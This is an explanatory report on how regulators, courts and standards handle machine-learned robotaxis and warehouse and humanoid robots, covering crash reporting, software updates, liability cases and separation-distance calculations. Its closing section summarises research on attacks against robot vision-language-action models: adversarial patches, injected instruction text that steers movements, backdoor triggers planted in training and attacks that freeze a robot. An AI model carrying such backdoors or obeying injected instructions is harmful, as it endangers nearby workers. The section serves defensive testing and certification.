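Another revision, from July, removed the choice of stopping place from the guidance on failures to reach a safe stop. If a robotaxi stops on a level crossing, the poor choice of place may not be reportable unless a train hits the vehicle, in which case the collision is reportable. The group agreed to revisit cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

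Practice lags behind the rules. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". It covers CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is designing a monitoring system because periodic inspections were never meant for software that changes between visits. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN set up a task force in September on exchanging information about scenarios. If the task force succeeds, companies could use each other's near misses as test cases.

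In the United States, NHTSA has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid a report by having the system switch off just before the crash. In June 2025, NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with property damage of $1,000 or less. A drop in reports after that date is therefore weak evidence that the cars became safer.

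In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sought approval to reinstate the collection for three years. The modified version would reduce the burden on companies and focus on "safety critical information". Fewer reports may make serious crashes easier to find, but reports of minor crashes can reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

California has faced the same choice over test drives. Companies there long had to report disengagements, when the system switches off or a test driver takes over. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) supported replacing these reports with reports of system failures relevant to the driving task. Many disengagements are routine, and a company could improve its count by telling test drivers to intervene less. The drawback is that the company must now judge which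 takeovers were relevant.

### Warning signs before a crash

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they reveal a danger only after it has caused harm. Leading indicators, such as near misses and short following distances, occur far more often and might reveal a danger earlier.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of leading indicators to the UN drafting group. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2, an American study that recorded people's everyday driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports the results as "area under the curve", here the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing scores 0.5. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

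These scores are good, but the measures would still produce many false alarms. If the values for crashes and normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal driving would catch about half of the crashes using following distance and 39% using time to collision. If one piece of driving in 10,000 ended in a crash, only about one in 1,000 of the pieces flagged by following distance would end in a crash. The scores are also high partly because two cars that are about to collide are necessarily close together.

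The indicators are more useful for comparing versions of a model. Suppose the robotaxis have two close approaches per 1,000 miles (an invented figure), or about 960 a week across the fleet. If a retrained model raised that rate by 20%, the maker would see nearly 200 more in the first week, well above the usual random variation of about 30. Injury crashes are so rare that the maker could easily miss a doubling in their rate even after three months.

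More close approaches may not mean more injuries, though. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* says that researchers have not yet established the link between leading indicators and risk, and cannot do so before deployment. It recommends collecting some of the data as soon as possible and using leading and lagging indicators together.

The link may also differ between human and machine-learned drivers. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) explains that the SHRP 2 researchers found crashes and near-crashes by first searching the recordings for signs such as harsh acceleration, swerving or the activation of a safety system. People usually brake or swerve when they notice they are about to hit someone. A robotaxi that passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist without detecting her does neither, so the same search would miss the incident. The maker needs a separate way to find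 these cases, such as running a larger, slower detector on the recordings overnight.

### Who checks an update

A maker that finds a problem will usually want to change the software. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the maker to have a software update management system, which an authority audits. Before each release, the maker must work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning.

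The maker is therefore the first to decide whether anyone else reviews the change. Clearly, a retrained driving model needs reassessment and a new colour scheme for the passenger screen does not. A change to how often the camera washers run is harder to judge because it resembles maintenance but affects the images the model receives. Spray on a lens was one reason the robotaxi hit the cyclist.

Authorities also disagree with industry about who should check a manufacturer's processes. One UN proposal would have the same authority certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicles. Industry groups objected that a manufacturer with approvals from several countries would need the same system certified two or three times, and suggested that authorities agree to accept each other's certificates. The objection about cost is fair, but if one country audits the update process and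 another approves the car, each may assume the other has checked how the manufacturer retrains its model.

Reassessment takes time, and a car with a known fault can hurt someone in the meantime. Until the authority has reviewed the new model, the maker can reduce the risk by keeping the cars off certain streets, lowering their speed in rain or stopping the service.

In the United States, no authority approves an update before its release. A manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. A robotaxi company can send new software to every car before it files the recall, which is much faster than having owners visit a garage. NHTSA then has to find out whether the repair worked.

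### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

The district recorded more violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, opened its own investigation.

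No child was hurt, so injury records would not have shown the problem. It became known because the school district had its own cameras and published its count. Footage from the same cameras was then used to test the repair, and an authority could have asked Waymo to pass that test before releasing the software. A useful recall report for a machine-learned driving system would give the failure rate before and after the update, with enough encounters to show a difference. If the old model illegally passed one stopped bus in every 100 encounters, the new one would need about 300 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it was better.

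Police officers who see a driverless car illegally pass a school bus often have nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's maker, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice gives the regulator a record that the company did not write, though it is not a fine. Nineteen notices about school buses could put a robotaxi company's permit at risk, which would matter more to the company than a $200 ticket.

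### Who answers for harm in Britain

Britain treats punishment and compensation separately. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat while an authorised system drives is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose the immunity if they ignore a valid request to take over.

The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. The government can fine this company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation. Giving false safety information to the authorities, or withholding it, is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury. The robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator would share the responsibility and would, for example, deal with a car that has broken down. Much of this still depends on secondary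 legislation.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist would not have to prove what was wrong with the model. Insurers might still dispute that, but she would not have to wait for the outcome to be paid.

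Chen and Hynd say that if the DSSAD shows the system was in control, the company, not the user-in-charge, would be liable. But a system can be in control without being at fault, for example when a cyclist rides through a red light into a car that is driving well. The DSSAD record is most valuable when control has just passed between the system and the person. If a level 3 system asks for help one second before a crash, the time stamps prevent the company from claiming that the person was driving. The motoring federation FIA likewise demands that regulators everywhere keep responsibility from passing to the user while the system performs the driving task.

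### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product explicitly includes software. The maker is liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The cyclist might therefore have to prove that a model with millions of weights was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

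The directive makes this easier. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It presumes the same if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist may only need to show that the car was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her injury.

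The company can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by rerunning the recorded drive and showing that the car would have hit the cyclist even with a clean lens. A company that has lost its sensor data may find it difficult to rebut any of them, so the rules give companies a reason to keep good records.

The maker also can't avoid liability by arguing that the car was safe when it was sold if a later update under its control made the car dangerous, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. This rule suits a model that changes every three months. The starting date is less convenient, because two of the 500 robotaxis could look identical and run the same model but fall under different liability rules, depending on when each went into service.

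### American courts

In the United States, liability is mainly a matter of state law. An injured person can claim that someone was negligent or that the product was defective. In many states, a design defect claim requires evidence of a reasonable alternative design. That might be a corrected line in hand-written code, but for the robotaxi, an expert might have to show that other training data would have produced a safer model, which could involve training one.

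Such evidence is expensive. If the cyclist's injuries cost $50,000 and the experts would cost $200,000 (both figures are invented), few lawyers would take her case, even if her claim was clearly valid. Companies may therefore pay for deaths and severe injuries but rarely for less severe injuries, which are more common.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her movement history, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The system's designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

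When the system did recognise the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second. Uber had added this delay to reduce braking for false alarms, relying on the human operator to act. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

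The recordings gave investigators a detailed account of the crash, partly because the car used a modular system with object classes they could read. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of operators and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

The legal consequences were less balanced. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had a clear duty to watch the road, but she did not control the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking or the decision to leave one person alone with a monotonous task, and the people who did were not charged.

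### Cruise in San Francisco

The earlier example of a gap in a safety case, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, involved a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the woman and fled. The robotaxi then hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

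Cruise's cameras recorded this, and some of its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played a video in meetings with regulators but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings. It found no deliberate plan to deceive, but criticised Cruise's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators. The DMV said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

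Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports did not say that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

In this case the company itself was penalized, but the fines were for what it had reported, not for how its car had driven. A company that told the regulators everything on the first day might have kept its permits. This is a good incentive for honesty, but it does little to make companies look for such failures beforehand. The case also shows why authorities need the recording itself and not just the maker's description of it. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* concludes from the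 agency's investigations that recording requirements are needed.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

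The car had sent data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find this data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. The data gave the jury evidence about what the system had detected and whether it had warned McGee.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that no car could have prevented the crash. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

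The split seems a reasonable description of who controlled the risk. McGee chose to look away, while Tesla chose where Autopilot would work, how closely it would check the driver and how to advertise it. But this result took more than six years, even in a case with a death, a large possible award and an expert who could extract deleted data. Under the new EU directive, a court could have ordered Tesla to disclose the data much earlier and presumed a defect if it didn't.

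### Holding the maker to a human driver's duty of care

Koopman and Widen propose a simpler rule for such cases. A court would treat the automated system as a driver with the same duty of care as a person, and hold the maker responsible if the system breached that duty. The cyclist would only have to show that a careful human would have avoided her. Nobody would need to find a defect in the model, so an ordinary crash expert could give most of the evidence. She could also bring a product liability claim.

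Under this approach, a court in the Tempe case could have found the system negligent without discussing how it classified objects, because an attentive driver who saw someone pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact would have slowed down. The court would still have had to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber, because she was supervising a test car.

The standard of a careful human driver may be too low for a self-driving car. The robotaxi took 0.9 seconds to brake for the cyclist, and many attentive people would need at least that long. The company might therefore win, even though the car would have avoided her with a clean lens. Her lawyer could reply that a careful person slows down when they can't see properly. If that failed, she would have to argue under product liability law, with its expensive experts, that a machine should use the abilities it has.

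Companies raise the opposite objection, that they would have to pay for every strange mistake by a fleet that prevents many more injuries than it causes. At Waymo's current rate, the 500 robotaxis would be in about 17 injury crashes a year, compared with 94 for human drivers. Even if the maker paid for all 17, including those that other people caused, it would pay for less than a fifth as many crashes. A safe fleet should therefore be cheaper to insure than human drivers, and a company that would go bankrupt under a human driver's liability has a weak case for putting its cars on the road.

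Strict liability would go further by making the company pay without comparing the car to a human driver. Germany already makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault, and the British insurance rule has a similar effect for the injured person. Strict liability is quicker for the cyclist and avoids the problem of too low a standard. But it provides less information, because an insurer can pay her without anyone deciding whether the car drove badly. Koopman and Widen's rule would produce that decision, which a regulator could then use.

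Their rule still has to specify who the maker is, because one company may train the model, another may build the car and a third may run the service. In October 2026, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists unclear legal responsibility and the withholding of information between companies among the difficulties. If the model's supplier knew that the cameras needed cleaning every hour in rain but the operator didn't know, each might blame the other, and the cyclist would need both companies' records to find out who was right. A law could prevent this by making one named company answer to her for the whole system, as Britain's does for authorisation, and letting that company recover its costs from the others.

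## Certifying robots that use learned components

Identifying the company responsible for a robot can be even harder than identifying the maker of a robotaxi. A robot arm often leaves the factory without a gripper or an assigned task. A second company, the integrator, adds both, along with any fences and sensors. EU law usually treats such an arm as partly completed machinery, so the integrator counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine and must declare it safe.

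In Europe, a robot's manufacturer assesses the risks, checks the machine against the legal requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No authority approves the type first, as one would for a car. Authorities can challenge the declaration later, so robots in Europe are regulated in roughly the same way as cars in the United States. For a few categories, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation authorised by a member state.

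Robots also do more varied work than cars. The same arm might stack boxes, polish castings or fry chips, and its safety can't be compared with a human accident rate per mile, as a car's can. People often work within the robot's reach. To hand someone a part, it has to come within half a metre of them, which would be a near miss for a car passing a pedestrian.

A hypothetical warehouse robot has an arm on a wheeled base and packs boxes beside human packers. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken instructions into the robot's movements.

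### When EU law requires a third party

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers the warehouse robot but excludes road vehicles, so the robotaxi stays under vehicle law. It also excludes most household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. They need a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and for machines with built-in systems of this kind. The body can examine a sample of the type, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit.

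A safety function is a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase risk. The learned model's role therefore matters more than its size or complexity.

| What the learned model does in the warehouse robot | Notified body needed because of the model? |
|---|---|
| Chooses how to grip a box, while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm near people | No |
| Warns packers who come too close, in addition to the scanner | Probably not, if the safety argument doesn't count on the warning |
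| Decides when to stop for people, and keeps learning in service | Yes |
| Decides when to stop for people, but stopped learning before sale | Disputed |

Even where the law requires a notified body to assess a built-in system, the body examines only that system. It could assess the warehouse robot's person detector without looking at the model that decides where the arm puts a box.

### What "self-evolving" covers

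The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that most models have fixed parameters once they are in use. The rule could therefore cover nearly all learned safety functions or hardly any, depending on how the term is interpreted.

On a narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning in service counts as evolving by itself. Other parts of the regulation support this reading, such as the requirement that the manufacturer's risk assessment include hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. That requirement would be odd for a fixed model.

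On a broad reading, a model that learned before sale can count too. Intertek favours this reading and, as a certifier, would gain work from it, but the regulation's recital 55 also gives it some support (quoted in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, Gorenflos López, 2025). The recital exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed neural network meets the first condition once training ends, but nobody programmed it, in the ordinary sense, to recognise people. The regulation also allows the Commission to require assessment by a notified body where methods of assessing risk are uncertain, as they are for fixed networks.

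Gorenflos López, who works for the German engineering association VDMA, notes that many systems lie between the two extremes and that official guidance might settle the matter. It has not yet done so. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from the software company IBF Solutions, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission has published four chapters of its own guide and that the editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding.

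A manufacturer that wants to sell a fixed, learned person detector in January would therefore be wise to involve a notified body. If it assesses the detector without one and the broad reading prevails, it will have followed the wrong procedure.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The undefined term "self-evolving" also affects whether a robot's software is high-risk under the AI Act. AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions: the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product requires third-party assessment. If fixed models don't count as self-evolving, many learned safety functions would not meet the second condition.

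Until 2026, manufacturers expected to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements alongside machinery law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July, moved machinery into the group that already included vehicles. Products in this group mostly follow their own sector's law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

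The new rules for machinery are firmer than those for cars. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, not just take the Act's requirements into account. The added requirements must cover topics including risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may show compliance using those written for the AI Act.

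For up to 18 months, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions without these additions. They can still check them against the Machinery Regulation. Under the regulation, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

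Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. The vehicle regulations impose no similar duty. Since the explanations a model generates may have little to do with its actions, the warehouse robot could meet this duty more reliably with a light or a fixed message that conventional code triggers before the arm moves.

The rules on modifications do not cover all retraining. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities, but the term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not plan. Regular retraining by the manufacturer would therefore not count. A warehouse owner who retrained a robot to carry sheets of glass might take on those responsibilities if the change created a hazard that required new guards and changes to the safety controls.

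### The distance a robot must keep

The law sets general aims, and standards turn them into engineering requirements. Part 1 of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their applications. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace and replaced the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications". This is sensible because the same arm can be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife.

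A robot can protect people nearby by limiting the force of any contact, or by slowing and stopping before they reach it. For the second method, engineers calculate a separation distance. Let v_h be the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time of the sensors and controls, T_s the stopping time, B the robot's stopping distance and C the allowances for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it:

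S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, but the robot moves at full speed only during the reaction time. The table uses the usual walking speed of 1.6 m/s and invented values for a robot moving at 1 m/s. The learned detector takes 0.2 seconds longer to react than the conventional scanner.

| | Conventional scanner, reaction time 0.1 s | Learned detector, reaction time 0.3 s |
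|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.19 m | 1.71 m |

A circle with the larger radius covers about twice the floor area, so the robot would stop more often for people who are just walking past.

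The formula also assumes that the sensor detects the person at all. If the learned detector misses someone for another half second, the person and the robot get 1.3 metres closer, which is more than the whole distance calculated for the scanner. The integrator could add that half second to the reaction time, but would then have to show that the detector never takes longer.

### Why three million hours of testing are not enough

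Standards for machine controls express reliability as dangerous failures per hour. A common requirement for robots, performance level d, allows fewer than one per million hours. Makers of conventional safety devices use component data to calculate how often the hardware will fail, rather than waiting for failures, and they rely on strict development rules to keep errors out of the software.

As with the robotaxi's model, neither method works well for a learned detector, because it can miss a crouching packer without malfunctioning and has no complete specification.

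Testing alone would take far too long. For 95% confidence, the formula used earlier for road deaths gives −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶, or about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. This would take 342 years with one robot running day and night, or almost three and a half years with a hundred robots. Retraining the model during that time would weaken the evidence.

Staging the dangerous situations is of limited help. If people enter the robot's zone ten times an hour and every miss is dangerous, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours means the detector may miss no more than one entry in 10 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 30 million entries without a miss, which would take nine and a half years at one entry every ten seconds. The entries also have to be independent, so a few testers in the same overalls could not provide them. A later switch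 to dark winter jackets could invalidate the result.

### What the guidance on AI in safety functions allows

DGUV Forum (2026), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, concludes that AI can currently support safety functions but not replace them. Its reason is that safety functions have to be deterministic, traceable and open to validation, while AI systems behave probabilistically and often can't be fully explained. A network with fixed weights can be deterministic, though, and give the same output for the same image every time. The harder problem is that nobody can predict its output for an image it has never processed.

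The main international guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods are known for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that affects such a function only indirectly. It contains no binding requirements. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in early 2026.

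An older ISO report on machine learning and machinery applies only to systems designed to act within specific limits, according to AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021). It excludes systems whose behaviour beyond those limits could have unpredictable effects, so it may not cover a robot that accepts any spoken instruction.

Under a principle published by DGUV, German test bodies still allow AI assistance systems to help people, as long as the systems don't count as safety functions. A camera that warns a packer about an approaching robot arm can then go into service without a full safety proof, provided that the robot is safe enough without it. But packers may start to rely on the warning and pay less attention to the arm.

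### A conventional safety layer

The usual solution is similar to the run-time monitors for cars. The learned model controls the arm, while a certified scanner and a conventional safety controller slow or stop it when someone comes too close. The manufacturer can then use the shorter reaction time in the table, calculate the failure rate from component data, and retrain the model without repeating the proof for the scanner.

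This works better in a warehouse than on a road because certified scanners are readily available, speeds are low, and a wheeled robot that stops rarely blocks anyone, unlike a car that stops on a level crossing.

Changes to the model can still affect the risk. Suppose retraining makes the robot reach towards the packers twice as often. The safety layer then has to intervene twice as often, and any fault in it has twice as many chances to injure someone. The technical report describes this indirect effect. To detect it, the manufacturer should compare how often the safety layer intervenes before and after retraining.

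### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, because brakes hold the joints in place, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tipped over without resistance, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

The fall also changes the separation distance. Suppose that the fall takes one second (an invented figure) and that the robot can reach 1.7 metres in any direction. With the scanner's reaction time and the other values unchanged, the distance becomes

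1.6 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.1 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 3.86 m

This is more than three times the 1.19 metres for the wheeled robot. A person standing two metres away would be safe from the wheeled robot but not from the humanoid, and the emergency stop itself could cause the injury.

The Machinery Regulation requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation and that an emergency stop not create additional risks. It accepts that the state of the art may not allow a machine to meet every aim, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Makers of humanoid robots may rely on this exception, but their argument would be weak for a job that a robot on a stable wheeled base could do just as well.

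The manufacturer could instead keep the power on and let the robot balance while it stands still. The regulation allows this kind of stop if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. But people's safety then depends on the balance controller, which developers often train by machine learning, so the manufacturer again has to prove that a learned part is reliable, which is hard. The controller also can't keep the robot upright if the battery fails. A safer design might make the robot kneel before anyone comes within four metres, but the robot would then do little work in a busy warehouse.

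Existing standards don't cover actively balancing robots on industrial sites. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for legged robots and others that could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, with several stages remaining, and limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

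DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe. The European version is very unlikely to be ready when the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January. A humanoid that moves from a warehouse to a shop would instead come under ISO 13482, whose revision was awaiting formal approval. *ISO/WD 26264-1*, a page by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes another draft, which would set requirements for the data that developers use to train and test humanoids' models.

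### Harm from the task itself

A safety layer that checks distance, speed and force doesn't check whether the robot's actions are sensible. A warehouse robot could place a heavy box half over the edge of a shelf, with nobody nearby and every movement within its limits. An hour later, the box could fall on a packer. A kitchen robot could gently hand someone an open cup of boiling water.

Other tasks require the contact that the layer is meant to prevent. A force limit low enough to make every contact harmless would prevent a robot from lifting a 70-kilogram patient, which takes about 690 newtons.

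Conventional methods can only partly enforce the regulation's rule about a "defined task and movement space". A few lines of code can keep an arm inside a box-shaped space, but they can't check whether it has stacked the shelf safely. A general-purpose robot that follows any instruction barely has a defined task. The manufacturer can narrow the problem by listing permitted objects and adding simple checks, such as a gripper sensor that stops the robot from lifting more than 10 kilograms. For the remaining hazards, the manufacturer needs evidence about the model, such as tests with unfamiliar boxes, damaged shelves and ambiguous instructions.

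### Attacks on robot models

Vision-language-action models for robots can be misled in much the same ways as driving models. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) reports that a small coloured patch in the camera's view reduced the success rate on some simulated tasks to zero. This shows how easily the models fail, but failing a task, such as when an arm misses a box, does not necessarily endanger anyone.

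Attacks that let someone choose the robot's movement are more worrying. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding text to the instruction once, at the start of a task, can make commonly used models produce almost any movement. The effect often lasted for many steps. The added text didn't have to mention anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests could miss it.

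*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger during training. The attack worked nearly every time the trigger appeared and hardly changed performance on ordinary tasks. *FreezeVLA* (2025) used altered images to make models stop acting and ignore later instructions, with an average success rate of about 76%. A robot that freezes while holding a load over someone can be dangerous, and it may not respond to a spoken order to move away.

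Much of this evidence comes from simulation, and the attackers usually had access to the model's weights. Real attackers can also get that access when a robot is built on an openly available model, as many are.

A conventional safety layer defends well against some of these attacks. A patch on a box can't hide a packer from a laser scanner that doesn't use the camera, so the arm would still stop. The emergency stop should likewise act on the motors without passing through the model. Neither the scanner nor the emergency stop prevents an attacker from making the robot stack a shelf badly when nobody is near.

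The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This wording covers a misleading patch more clearly than the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules do, because it isn't limited to threats to electronic components. It is also hard to argue that a published attack was unforeseeable. The integrator of the warehouse robot should therefore test the model with altered images and instructions, and repeat the tests after retraining. But if the model performs no safety function, no notified body has to check those tests before the robot goes into service.
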